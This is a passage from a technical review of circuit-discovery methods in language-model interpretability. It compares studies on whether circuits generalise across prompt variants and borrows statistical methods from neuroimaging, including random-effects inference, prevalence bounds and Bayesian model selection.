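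| Méloux and colleagues | IOI, Greater-Than | Paraphrasing | EAP-IG | Edge overlap | GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B | Circuits overlap heavily |

The task and the kind of variation probably explain much of the disagreement. Rai and colleagues used the same method and measure throughout, yet their results depended on the task. For sequence completion, the task most like copying, all nine pairs transferred both ways, which is consistent with Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. For IOI, four of the 21 pairs failed in both directions. Adding a third person to an IOI sentence may require extra steps, whereas copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten distracting words from their copying prompts, transfer efficiency was still 96.7%.

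The discovery method is a less likely explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their analysis with EAP-IG, and the edges it found were quite different from ACDC's (overlaps between 0.28 and 0.60). Its circuits were also poor unless they were larger than ACDC's. But across ten circuit sizes, the EAP-IG circuits were never more than 4.6 percentage points more accurate on their own frequency band than on the others.

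Model size doesn't explain the conflict well either. GPT-2 small is about the size of the second-smallest Pythia model, and none of its seven IOI pairs transferred in both directions.

The measure of success could matter more. Suppose the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for the wrong name by 3.5 in the full model and by 1 in a transferred circuit. The circuit's accuracy is perfect, but its faithfulness is about 0.29 if the empty circuit scores 0, so the same result could count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

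The studies also transferred different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly measured how much a band's own edges add to a core that all bands share, while Rai and colleagues ran whole circuits. Rai and colleagues most often found transfer in one direction only, and they might have classed the lopsided transfer of whole circuits in Pythia-1.4B the same way.

Faithfulness scores can make a circuit appear to fail when the model has only a weak preference. Suppose again that an empty circuit has a logit difference of 0. A circuit whose logit difference is 1 below the model's then has a faithfulness of 0.75 if the model's logit difference is 4, but −19 if it is 0.05. On one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80. They attribute most such extreme scores to the small denominator.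 Averaging the logit differences over many prompts before dividing makes these scores less likely, but a comparison of single prompts should also report the raw shortfall.

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded a noise threshold, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. That threshold covers uncertainty in testing a circuit but not in finding it. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant could also transfer imperfectly, so some of the smaller failures may be noise.

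The two studies that measured only overlap may disagree because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits pooled over whole datasets. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of sentence types, the pooled circuits can be similar even when each type has its own circuit.

Some changes to a prompt also change the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added a polite, random or insulting word to questions. In attribution graphs, influence shifted from core features towards features sensitive to the added word. But most of the models they tested also answered less accurately, so the shift may show how reasoning goes wrong rather than a second way of getting the right answer.

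### A sequence of tests

No single test separates the three explanations, but each predicts a different pattern across several tests. Take two kinds of prompt, such as IOI sentences with the indirect object first and with the subject first:

| Test | If the mechanisms differ | If the scores are noisy | If the search chooses among equivalent circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the extraction within each kind | Overlap is higher within a kind than between kinds | Overlap is low everywhere but rises with more prompts or exact scores | Overlap stays low everywhere, even with more prompts and exact scores |
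| Transfer the circuits both ways | Circuits lose faithfulness in at least one direction | Circuits do about equally well, or equally badly, on both kinds | Circuits work in both directions |
| Swap internal states | Swaps within a kind work better than swaps between kinds | Both work equally well | Both work equally well |
| Divide the prompts at random | The real kinds differ more than random groups | The real kinds differ no more than random groups | The real kinds differ no more than random groups |

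The first step should be to repeat the extraction, which shows how much overlap to expect when the task hasn't changed. The first repeats should use exactly the same prompts and change only the search order or random seed, and later ones should use new prompts of the same kind. In the copying experiment, 57% to 82% of the edges found in every condition also appeared in all three repeats, compared with only 1% to 2% of the edges found in just one condition. Yet circuits worked almost equally well on prompts from another repeat, as we would expect if the search were choosing among equivalent circuits.

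A transfer test needs circuits that work on their own prompts, since a poor circuit will fail everywhere. It should also include random sets of edges of the same size as the circuits. If each circuit fails on the other's prompts, that is stronger evidence of different mechanisms than if only one fails, because the harder kind of prompt may use the same mechanism with a few additional steps.

Swapping internal states between prompts doesn't involve a circuit, so errors in circuit discovery can't affect the result. The researcher should try the swap at every layer, because a successful swap at a late layer reveals little about the earlier steps. In the copying experiment, swaps at the first three layers never transferred the other prompt's answer.

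To divide the inputs at random, the researcher shuffles their labels and then repeats the comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement, with three frequency bands in each of three repeats. Three labels can be assigned in 6 ways within a repeat, which gives 6³ = 216 assignments in total. In Pythia-410M, no other assignment gave a larger advantage than the real one, so the p-value was 1/216, or about 0.005, and 0.023 after correction for testing five models. A significant difference may still be very small, as it was here.

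Shuffling is misleading if the researcher formed the groups by clustering the same circuits. Clustering puts similar circuits together, so the groups will differ more than random ones even if the similarities are noise. This is the same mistake as choosing a voxel for its large response and then reporting that response. The researcher should form the groups with one set of names and test them with another.

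A positive control checks that the tests can detect a known difference. In the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules, circuits were 99.9% accurate on new prompts for their own rule and 57.7% accurate on the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. All six models met the success criteria, which were set in advance. Those two rules relied on different kinds of component, so a control for IOI should instead plant two mechanisms that share most of their heads.

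## The level of detail at which a description can be shared

Two prompts can use the same MLP block without using the same neurons inside it. Their circuits then match at the level of blocks but not neurons. An even coarser description could leave out the model's parts and describe only an algorithm that the model follows on both prompts. Finer units can distinguish one task from another more clearly, but they may leave very little that all the prompts have in common.

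### Components and neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares two levels of detail on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. It uses 1,000 prompts per task and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each model has 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

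For each prompt, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and took the top 10% as the per-input circuit Cᵢ. The task circuit S contains the units that appear in at least half of the per-input circuits. They then measured how much of each prompt's circuit the task circuit covers:

reuse = (1/n) Σ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where n is the number of prompts. Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Units a, b and c each appear in at least two of them, so they make up S. It covers 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the three circuits, and reuse is 0.67.

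Median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. When only units that appeared in every prompt's circuit counted as reused, mean reuse for components fell to 38.5%. Mean reuse for neurons was effectively zero even when units had to appear in far fewer of the circuits.

However, high reuse is almost guaranteed when there are few units to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its circuits for addition prompts contained 24 components, of which 23.7 on average were MLP blocks. If EAP-IG had picked 24 of the 26 blocks at random on each prompt, each block would appear in about 92% of the circuits, so all 26 would enter the task circuit and reuse would be 100%. The high reuse in this model shows that EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks above heads on nearly every prompt, but it is weak evidence that the same blocks are necessary for each prompt. By contrast, if a random 10% of neurons were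 picked on each prompt, almost none would appear in half of the circuits, and reuse would be about zero.

### Whether the shared components belong to the task

Components that recur on every addition prompt might also recur on every other kind of prompt. To find out, Li and Subramani set the units of one task's circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on all six tasks. They summarised the results as

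specificity gap = (loss from ablating the task's own circuit) − (mean loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits)

They also compared each task circuit with a random set with the same number and type of units. They defined the circuit's necessity as the difference in accuracy divided by the intact model's accuracy. They repeated everything with relevance patching (RelP), an attribution method that replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one.

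| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits recur within a task but are not specific to it. Ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In neuron circuits, few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt, but removing them hurt their own task far more than other tasks. The difference between the two kinds of circuit remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

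The result for components is less surprising because the ablation removed nearly every MLP block. EAP-IG's circuits for addition prompts included nearly all of these blocks in all five models, and all 28 in both Llama models. A model without its MLP blocks would probably fail at any task, so the specificity gap would be close to zero even if some of the blocks mattered more for addition. In the Gemma models, the task circuits use at least 19 of the 26 blocks, which also leaves too few to build a random set of the same composition for comparison. With RelP, whose component circuits included fewer MLP blocks, the two Gemma models had gaps of about 13 points, but the other three models' gaps stayed near zero.

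Li and Subramani also divided each pair of task circuits into shared components and components found in only one circuit, this time keeping only components that appeared on every prompt. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks, so a circuit that looks unspecific as a whole can contain a task-specific part.

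In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when there is nothing for them to copy. The other two attended to words relevant to the task at hand. A researcher who studied only IOI could easily have described these heads as part of the IOI mechanism.

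The choice of attribution method changed the component circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same prompt were weakly correlated (0.36). Components recur more than neurons under both methods, but which components recur depends on the method.

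### What shared features represent

Features are finer than components and, unlike most neurons, tend to stand for one concept, so they might combine the advantages of both levels. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries containing 425,984 features in total. Mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and about a tenth of the size. Dictionaries four times as large gave similar results on the three tasks tested, even though they could have lowered reuse by splitting features more finely.

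A pooled feature circuit can miss features that matter for the task, as happened with IOI. Ablating all 256 features in the IOI task circuit left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated each prompt's own top features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability shrank by a factor of at least 160,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, but each prompt's own set was several times larger than the shared one, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more features.

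*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* finds a core of recurring features that looks more stable, although the rest of each attribution graph varies from prompt to prompt. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. The researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then traced the graphs back from the probe's score instead of from the next token.

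To measure this core, the researchers used a regression to find the features whose activity best predicted the probe's score. They then counted how often these features appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts. The best predictors appeared 6 to 21 times as often as expected for a random feature.

This comparison favours the predictors. A feature that is active on only two prompts out of 100 can't explain much of the variation in the probe's score, so choosing good predictors favours common features. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, so a random feature is a weak baseline. A harder comparison would use features that are as common as the predictors on this kind of text but predict the score poorly.

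A recurring feature may also have little to do with the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. The researchers think it detects the kind of text rather than its sentiment. As with the IOI template features, the prompts may share a setting rather than the computation that distinguishes one answer from another.

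Shimgekar and colleagues define a core differently. They trace a graph for each perturbed version of a question, scale the activations within each graph, and calculate every feature's variance across the versions. Features with low variance form the core. But a feature that stays at 0.01 on every version has zero variance, just like one that stays at 0.9, so an ablation is needed to show that a stable feature matters.

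### Letting the input choose the algorithm

A description can specify which intermediate quantities a model computes without specifying the edges or features involved. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger express such descriptions as causal models in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and wrote several causal models of how it might do this. One computes P = X + Y and then adds Z. Another computes P = Y + Z and then adds X. A third computes the whole sum in one step.

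Interchange interventions can distinguish between causal models that define P differently. Suppose GPT-2 is adding X + Y + Z, with the values 2 + 5 + 9, and the researcher replaces the part of its internal state that is supposed to hold P with the same part from its run on 1 + 3 + 4. If P is X + Y, its new value is 4 and the output should be 4 + 9 = 13. If P is Y + Z, its new value is 7 and the output should be 2 + 7 = 9. If P is the whole sum, the output should be 8. The faithfulness of a causal model here is the share of swaps for which it correctly predicts GPT-2's answer. This is a different measure from the faithfulness of a circuit.

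GPT-2 held the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only the complete sum remained by layer 11. In the layers between, every causal model with an intermediate step predicted the results of some swaps correctly and others incorrectly. Pîslar and colleagues inferred that GPT-2 is at different stages of the calculation on different inputs. Some of the incorrect predictions could also be due to locating P imprecisely.

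Their solution is a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups and applies a different causal model to each. They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical division by the size of X:

| Inputs | Intermediate step | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X from 1 to 3 | P = X + Y | 2 + 5 + 9, so P = 7 | 7 + 9 = 16 |
| X from 4 to 6 | P = Y + Z | 5 + 2 + 9, so P = 11 | 5 + 11 = 16 |
| X from 7 to 10 | P = X + Y + Z | 8 + 1 + 7, so P = 16 | 16 |

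The causal model in the last row is trivial. It was perfectly faithful at every layer, but it does not break the calculation into steps. If we assigned every input to it, we would have a completely faithful description that all the inputs share and that explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure a description's strength:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

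In the table, X is 7 or more for 400 of the 1,000 possible inputs, so the strength is 0.6. Assigning those 400 inputs to one of the other causal models would raise the strength to 1, but faithfulness would fall if GPT-2 does not add the numbers in the same order as that model.

To find the groups, the researchers record which swaps each causal model predicts correctly for every pair of inputs. They set a minimum faithfulness, such as 0.9, and add inputs to each causal model, starting with those whose swaps it predicts correctly most often, until faithfulness would drop below the minimum. They then assign the largest group of inputs to its causal model and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

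On both addition and a Boolean logic task, combined models covered more inputs than single models when the required faithfulness was at least 0.9. At perfect faithfulness on the logic task, single models covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. When the required faithfulness was only 0.8, single models covered as many inputs as the combinations did.

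Some of this gain comes from having more causal models, which gives each input more chances to fit one. The researchers also used the same swaps to form the groups and to score them, but they could set some aside for the final test. They could also check whether a simple rule, such as one based on the size of X, predicts which group an input belongs to. Without such a rule, the combined model records where each algorithm works but can't predict which one GPT-2 will use on a new kind of input.

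### Counting patterns of connection

Motif counting compares the shapes of graphs without matching their nodes. A motif is a small pattern of connections, usually among three nodes, that occurs more often than expected by chance. Biologists introduced the method in 2002 to study networks such as gene regulation networks.

Influence in an attribution graph runs only forwards, so three connected nodes can form just four patterns. In a chain, A affects B and B affects C. In a fork, A affects both B and C. In a convergence, A and B both affect C. In a feedforward loop, A affects C directly and also through B. The researcher counts each pattern and compares the count with randomised versions of the graph:

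z = (observed count − mean count in randomised graphs) / (standard deviation in randomised graphs)

If a graph has 40 feedforward loops and its randomised versions have 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, then z is 3. The randomised graphs should keep the order of the layers and each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. Otherwise the scores could merely reflect the fact that a transformer has no backward connections. Scores also tend to grow with graph size, so researchers rescale each graph's list of scores before comparing graphs.

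Prompts that have no features in common can still be compared by how their features connect. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas might promote "Austin" both directly and through a feature for Texas. A prompt about Oakland and Sacramento could have the same pattern of connections with entirely different features.

But the count discards what the nodes represent, and usually the sign and strength of the edges. A feature that detects a repeated name and suppresses that name both directly and through another feature also forms a feedforward loop. The two graphs would match even though one loop recalls a fact and the other rules out a wrong answer. Every layer of a transformer can use the output of all earlier layers, so such loops should be common whatever the task. Similar counts on two prompts are evidence of a shared algorithm only if prompts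 for unrelated tasks have clearly different counts.

### Regional differences and common networks in the brain

Psychiatric brain imaging is a close parallel. *Regional, circuit and network heterogeneity of brain abnormalities in psychiatric disorders* (Segal, Parkes and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,294 people with one of six diagnoses, including depression and schizophrenia. The researchers used scans of 1,196 healthy people to estimate how much grey matter to expect in each of 1,032 brain regions, given a person's age, sex and scanning site. They then looked for regions where a patient's grey matter volume was more than 2.6 standard deviations from the expected value.

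Most patients had at least one brain region with unusually low volume, but no region was abnormal in more than 7% of the people with any one diagnosis. Segal and colleagues then used functional connectivity from 150 separate healthy people to find which other regions normally work together with the abnormal ones. Up to 53% of the people with schizophrenia had an abnormality linked to the same region. The researchers also sorted the regions into ten large networks and groups of deep structures, and counted a network as affected if it contained at least one abnormal region. Across these two coarser levels, up to 56% of the people with the same diagnosis shared a linked region or an affected network.

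Much of that increase would occur by chance. If volumes follow a bell curve, about 0.5% of healthy people will fall below the cutoff in any given region. With 1,000 cortical regions in seven networks, an average network has 143 regions. If abnormalities were independent, the chance of at least one in such a network would be

1 − 0.995¹⁴³ ≈ 0.51

So half of all healthy people would have the same network affected, even though any single region would be abnormal in only one person in 200. The true share is probably lower because abnormalities in neighbouring regions tend to occur together, but the example shows why 56% is hard to interpret without a comparison.

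Segal and colleagues first shuffled the labels of patients and healthy people to test whether patients shared abnormalities in an area more often than healthy people do. In schizophrenia, they did in about 75% of cortical areas at the level of connected regions. But the patients also had more abnormalities, about 13 each compared with 5 in the healthy group. The second test therefore kept each person's number of abnormalities but placed them at random locations. Almost all the differences disappeared, so most of the shared involvement came from how many abnormalities patients had rather than where they were. The only differences that remained significant were three areas in bipolar disorder and one in depression at the level of connected regions, and one network in schizophrenia and two in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder at the level of networks.

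Using connectivity adds another source of agreement. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) showed that this kind of analysis essentially averages the rows for the damaged regions in one fixed table of connectivity. Suppose regions A, B and C each have a connectivity of 0.6 with a hub, 0.1 with one another and 1 with themselves. If patients' damage is spread evenly over A, B and C, the average is 0.6 at the hub and 0.4 at each of the other regions. The map is highest at the hub even though no patient has damage there, and the same would happen for any disorder with scattered damage.

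Van den Heuvel and colleagues examined maps from Segal's data and found that they correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with the total connectivity of each region. The healthy group's map looked much the same. Of the 78 published maps they could test from across the field, 70 did not differ significantly from maps of random damage. In The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Siddiqi, who has published many such maps, replies that his group accounted for the overlap with statistical tests, including tests of specificity. Van den Heuvel and colleagues consider those tests largely redundant, because the maps of other disorders used for comparison also converge on total connectivity. Their criticism concerns averaged connectivity maps and does not undermine the finding that individual regions differ from patient to patient.

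### Why coarser units agree more, and how to control for it

Suppose a researcher groups neurons into blocks and counts a block as used on a prompt if at least one of its neurons is used. Every prompt that uses a neuron also uses its block, so the share of prompts that use a block is at least as high as the share that use any one of its neurons. With large blocks, the share soon reaches 100%, because different prompts can use the same block through different neurons. A per-input circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24,000 neurons spread over 26 blocks, so practically every prompt would use every block, even if the neurons were chosen at random.

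This guarantee applies to how often a unit recurs, but not to every measure of overlap. For example, if two circuits share three neurons in one block, and each has one more neuron in a block the other doesn't use, their Jaccard overlap is 3/5 for neurons but only 1/3 for blocks. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to Li and Subramani's comparison, because they scored components and neurons separately and took the top 10% at each level. However, the small number of blocks in their comparison had a similar effect.

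Researchers can adapt the psychiatric study's controls to circuits. They could keep each prompt's features but assign them to random groups the same sizes as the real supernodes, using the same random groups on every prompt. If the real supernodes recur no more often than the random groups, grouping alone explains the agreement. The random groups should also contain features about as common as those in the real supernodes, because a feature that is active on almost every prompt would make any group containing it recur.

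Prompts for unrelated tasks serve as the equivalent of the healthy group. A supernode that recurs on 90% of IOI prompts and 85% of addition prompts is probably part of the model's general machinery. Ablating it should then show whether it matters, and whether it matters more for IOI than for the other tasks. Li and Subramani's results suggest ablating small groups of units, because removing most of the MLP blocks at once damages every task too much to reveal which one depended on them.

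## What a pooled description should claim about its inputs

When researchers report that an edge belongs to GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, they might mean that the edge helps on average, or that most IOI prompts use it. They might also mean that one family of prompts uses it while another relies on different edges, or that it is part of a core shared by every prompt, with each prompt adding its own edges. The pooled circuit looks the same in all four cases, but each claim needs different evidence. Brain imaging researchers have developed statistical methods for all four.

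### One dataset with two families

Suppose a model uses one set of edges, A, on 70 of 100 prompts and a completely different set, B, on the other 30. Each edge scores 1 on the prompts where the model uses it and 0 on the rest, so the mean score is 0.7 for edges in A and 0.3 for edges in B.

| Description | Edges it contains | Prompts it misdescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges with a mean above 0.5 | A | The 30 that use B |
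| Union of the per-input circuits | A and B | All 100, if it stands for a single computation |
| Two families | A for 70 prompts, B for 30 | None, if every prompt is in the right family |

The union may have perfect faithfulness, because it contains everything needed for each prompt. Rai and colleagues produced a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B by mixing equal numbers of addition prompts and entity-binding prompts, which ask what is in a particular box. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also appeared in the separate circuits for both tasks, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Since each task supplied half of the prompts, a mechanism's share of the edges is a poor measure of how many inputs involve it.

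The usual pipeline adds top-ranked edges until average faithfulness reaches 80%, so it could include only part of a mechanism. Suppose 70 prompts use mechanism A and 30 use mechanism B, every prompt has the same logit difference, and the edges each prompt uses contribute equally to it. A alone then has an average faithfulness of 70%, so the pipeline adds a third of B's edges to reach 80%. The resulting circuit is complete for the 70 prompts but recovers only a third of the logit difference on the other 30. If 85 prompts used A and 15 used B, A alone would pass the threshold, and the pipeline would leave B out. Rai and colleagues warn that pooling may recover only part of a mechanism that few examples use.

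A description with two families avoids these errors but is harder to apply, because someone has to decide which family each new prompt belongs to. Rai and colleagues do not solve that problem.

### What an average can show

Early fMRI group studies used fixed-effects analysis, which asks whether the average effect in the people scanned differs from zero. Random-effects analysis, introduced to fMRI in 1998, treats those people as a sample and asks about the population they came from. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, explain the difference with a model that has two sources of variation. People's true effects vary around a population mean μ with variance σ₂², and measurement noise adds variance σ₁². The estimate for one person therefore follows the distribution

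estimate ~ N(μ, σ₁² + σ₂²)

A fixed-effects test counts only measurement noise as uncertainty, while a random-effects test also counts variation in the true effect from person to person. Suppose 16 people have a mean effect of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 1/√16 = 0.25 with fixed effects and √17/√16 ≈ 1.03 with random effects. The same data therefore give a test statistic of 4 with fixed effects and about 1 with random effects.

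Exact patching has no measurement noise, so a researcher who patches an edge on 1,000 prompts knows its mean effect on those prompts exactly. Whether the mean holds for other prompts depends on where the 1,000 came from. Suppose they came from 15 templates, and the edge's score varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3 and within a template with a standard deviation of 0.6. Treating the prompts as independent would give a standard error of √(0.45/1,000), or about 0.02. For a claim about new templates, the standard error is √(0.09/15 + 0.36/1,000), or about 0.08. Generating more prompts from the same 15 templates would hardly reduce it.

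Even a correct random-effects test assesses only the mean, which a minority can raise. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, simulated groups of 20 people, varying how many responded to a task and how large the effect was. They drew the responders' results from a normal distribution centred on the effect and the others' from one centred on zero. When the effect was large enough, the group result could be highly significant (p < 0.001) with only half the people responding.

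For example, suppose ten of 20 people have an average response of 4, the other ten average 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The group mean is 2 and the standard deviation across all 20 is about 2.3, which gives a t statistic of about 3.9 and a p-value just under 0.001.

Circuit studies use many more prompts than this, so a much smaller minority of them can produce a significant result. If an edge scores 1 on 20 of 1,000 prompts and 0 on the rest, t is about 4.5. The mean is above zero, but a researcher who concluded that the model uses this edge for the task would be wrong about 98% of the prompts.

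The mean is even less informative when a measure can't be negative. Many imaging studies train a classifier to distinguish two conditions using a person's brain activity, then test whether the average accuracy across people is above 50%. Allefeld and colleagues point out that true accuracy can't be below chance, because a brain region carries either some information about the conditions or none. The population mean can therefore be 50% only if everyone's true accuracy is 50%, and a significant result shows only that some people have the effect. In their simulations, greater variation between people made a significant result more likely in this test but less likely in an ordinary test of activation.

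An edge's absolute score has the same property, as does the KL divergence that ACDC uses. If an edge's mean absolute score under exact patching is above zero, the model uses that edge on at least one prompt in the dataset, but it may not use it on any others.

### The share of inputs that use a mechanism

Allefeld and colleagues would replace the question about the mean with one about prevalence, the share of the population that has the effect. Their method looks at the lowest accuracy in a sample of N people. Let p be the probability that someone without the effect would score at least that high by chance, and let γ be the prevalence. The probability that all N people score that high is at most

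[(1 − γ)p + γ]ᴺ

This is an upper limit because it assumes that everyone with the effect is certain to score high enough. Setting it equal to the significance level α gives a lower bound on the prevalence:

γ₀ = (α^(1/N) − p) / (1 − p)

With 12 people, α = 0.05 and p = 0.26, the bound is 0.70, so the researcher can conclude that more than 70% of the population has the effect. Even if p were 0, the bound would be only 0.78. The same formula gives the 47% mentioned earlier for a feature that appears in all four people scanned.

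Allefeld and colleagues tried the method on scans of 12 people looking at pictures of different kinds of objects. About 27% of voxels carried information about the kind of object in at least some people. In roughly half of those voxels, the bound was 0.70, the highest value possible with that sample and number of random relabellings. They suggest calling an effect typical only if a majority of the population has it.

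The lowest score is a poor guide when many inputs lack the effect. In the example with 100 prompts, suppose the scores are noisy and the lowest comes from one of the 30 prompts that don't use A. The method would then fail about 59% of the time to show that even one prompt uses A.

Counting is simpler for circuits, because a researcher can ablate A on each prompt separately. If this removes most of the logit difference on 70 of 100 randomly drawn prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts in the whole distribution is about 60% to 79%. The count depends on how large a loss qualifies as "using" A, so it is worth repeating at several cutoffs. It could also miss some prompts that use A, because backup heads can compensate for the ablation.

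The share also depends on which prompts the researcher generated. If the model uses A whenever the indirect object comes first, that rule is a more useful finding than the share because it would still hold if the mix of prompts changed.

### Which family each input belongs to

Some brain imaging results look like mixtures. The Transmitter's *During decision-making, brain shows multiple distinct subtypes of activity* describes a study of 50 adults who did three decision-making tasks. Clustering divided the participants' activity into three patterns on two of the tasks and two patterns on the third. In each task, one pattern included increased activity in the default mode network, which researchers usually associate with rest. But activity during a working memory task was fairly similar in everyone. A mixture may therefore be the right description for one task and unnecessary for another.

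Researchers who already have competing explanations can estimate how common each one is, using a method from *Bayesian model selection for group studies* (Stephan, Penny and colleagues, 2009). For each person, they calculate the evidence for every candidate model, which is the probability of that person's data if the model is correct. Older fixed-effects comparisons multiplied the evidence across people, which assumes that one model is right for everybody. The 2009 method, random-effects model selection, lets each person have a different model.

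Rosa, Bestmann and colleagues (2010), in *Bayesian model selection maps for group studies*, set out the calculation. It starts with αₖ = 1 for every model k and repeats two steps until the values settle:

gₙₖ ∝ (evidence for model k in person n) · exp(ψ(αₖ))

αₖ = 1 + Σ gₙₖ, summed over people

Here gₙₖ is the probability that person n's data came from model k, scaled so that each person's probabilities add up to 1. The digamma function ψ behaves much like a logarithm, so a model that is common in the group starts with more weight for each person. The estimated frequency of model k in the population is αₖ divided by the sum of all the α values.

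A single person can make the two approaches disagree. Suppose the log evidence favours model 2 by a margin of 2 in each of eleven people and favours model 1 by 30 in the twelfth. The fixed-effects calculation adds these up and favours model 1 by 8, which gives odds of about 3,000 to 1 that everyone uses model 1. The random-effects calculation instead estimates that model 2 is right for 84% of the population. Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real scans of 12 people, where one outlier determined the fixed-effects result at some locations.

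Researchers often report the exceedance probability φ, which is the probability that one model is more common than any other. It can be high even when the evidence that the frequencies differ at all is weak. A corrected version, which *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* uses, is

protected φ = (1 − BOR) · φ + BOR / K

where K is the number of models and BOR is the probability that all of them are equally common. With two models, φ = 0.95 and BOR = 0.4, the protected value is only 0.77.

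To apply this to circuits, a researcher could treat A and B as the competing models and use the language model's outputs under several interventions as the data for each prompt. *Limitations of Variational Laplace-Based Dynamic Causal Modelling for Multistable Cortical Circuits* is a partial precedent because it compares models across simulated trials instead of people. The software described in *VBA* returns the frequencies and the values of gₙₖ, and the gₙₖ values would show which family each prompt probably belongs to.

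The method would still count a prompt that used a third mechanism towards A or B, because it can choose only among the circuits it is given. The researcher would also have to decide how large an error to expect from a correct circuit, since a language model's output has no random noise of its own. If the assumed error is too small, almost every prompt will seem to be overwhelming evidence for one circuit or the other.

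### A shared core with individual departures

Harrison, Woolrich and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Probabilistic Functional Modes from resting state fMRI*, estimate group and individual brain maps together. They divide resting activity into modes, which are sets of locations whose activity rises and falls together. For each location in a mode, three numbers describe the group: the probability π that a person has an effect there, the mean size μ of the effect when it is present, and its standard deviation σ across people. One person's weight at that location is then

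weight ~ N(μ, σ²) with probability π, and 0 otherwise

This description distinguishes edges that have the same mean score. An edge that scores 0.3 on every prompt has π = 1 and μ = 0.3, while one that scores 1 on 30% of prompts and 0 on the rest has π = 0.3 and μ = 1.

In *Modelling subject variability in the spatial and temporal characteristics of functional modes* (2020), Harrison, Bijsterbosch and colleagues extended the method, now called PROFUMO, and ran it on data from 1,000 people. Many earlier methods fix the group map and then adapt it to each person, but PROFUMO also uses the individual maps to update the group estimate. The newer version replaces the exact zeros with small random weights, because nearly every location correlates weakly with every mode.

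In the example with 100 prompts, such a model would give π = 0.7 for each edge in A and π = 0.3 for each edge in B. But those numbers alone don't show that the edges in A occur together and never with those in B. To show that, researchers need the individual estimates or a mixture.

GIMME (group iterative multiple model estimation) does a similar job for networks of brain regions. It first adds to everyone's network the connections that would improve the fit for most people, often 75% of them. It then adds further connections for each person separately, and estimates the strength of every connection separately for each person. With a 75% threshold, A and B could be added only in the individual stage. With a 51% threshold, A would enter all 100 networks, although its estimated strength should be close to zero on the 30 prompts that use B.

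A shared core isn't necessarily enough to perform a task. Stelzer and colleagues imagine three people who each need several brain areas for a task but have only a few of those areas in common. A group map would show only the shared areas, which could not perform the task in any of the three people. Similarly, the edges shared by Pythia-1.4B's copying circuits across all five conditions mostly failed at the task on their own. Researchers should therefore test the core alone before describing it as the mechanism.

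### How a group estimate can erase a rare mechanism

Estimating the group and the individuals together helps most when the individual scores are noisy, because it pulls each score towards the group mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose true scores vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and an estimated score x has an error variance of v. The best linear estimate of the true score is

μ + w(x − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + v)

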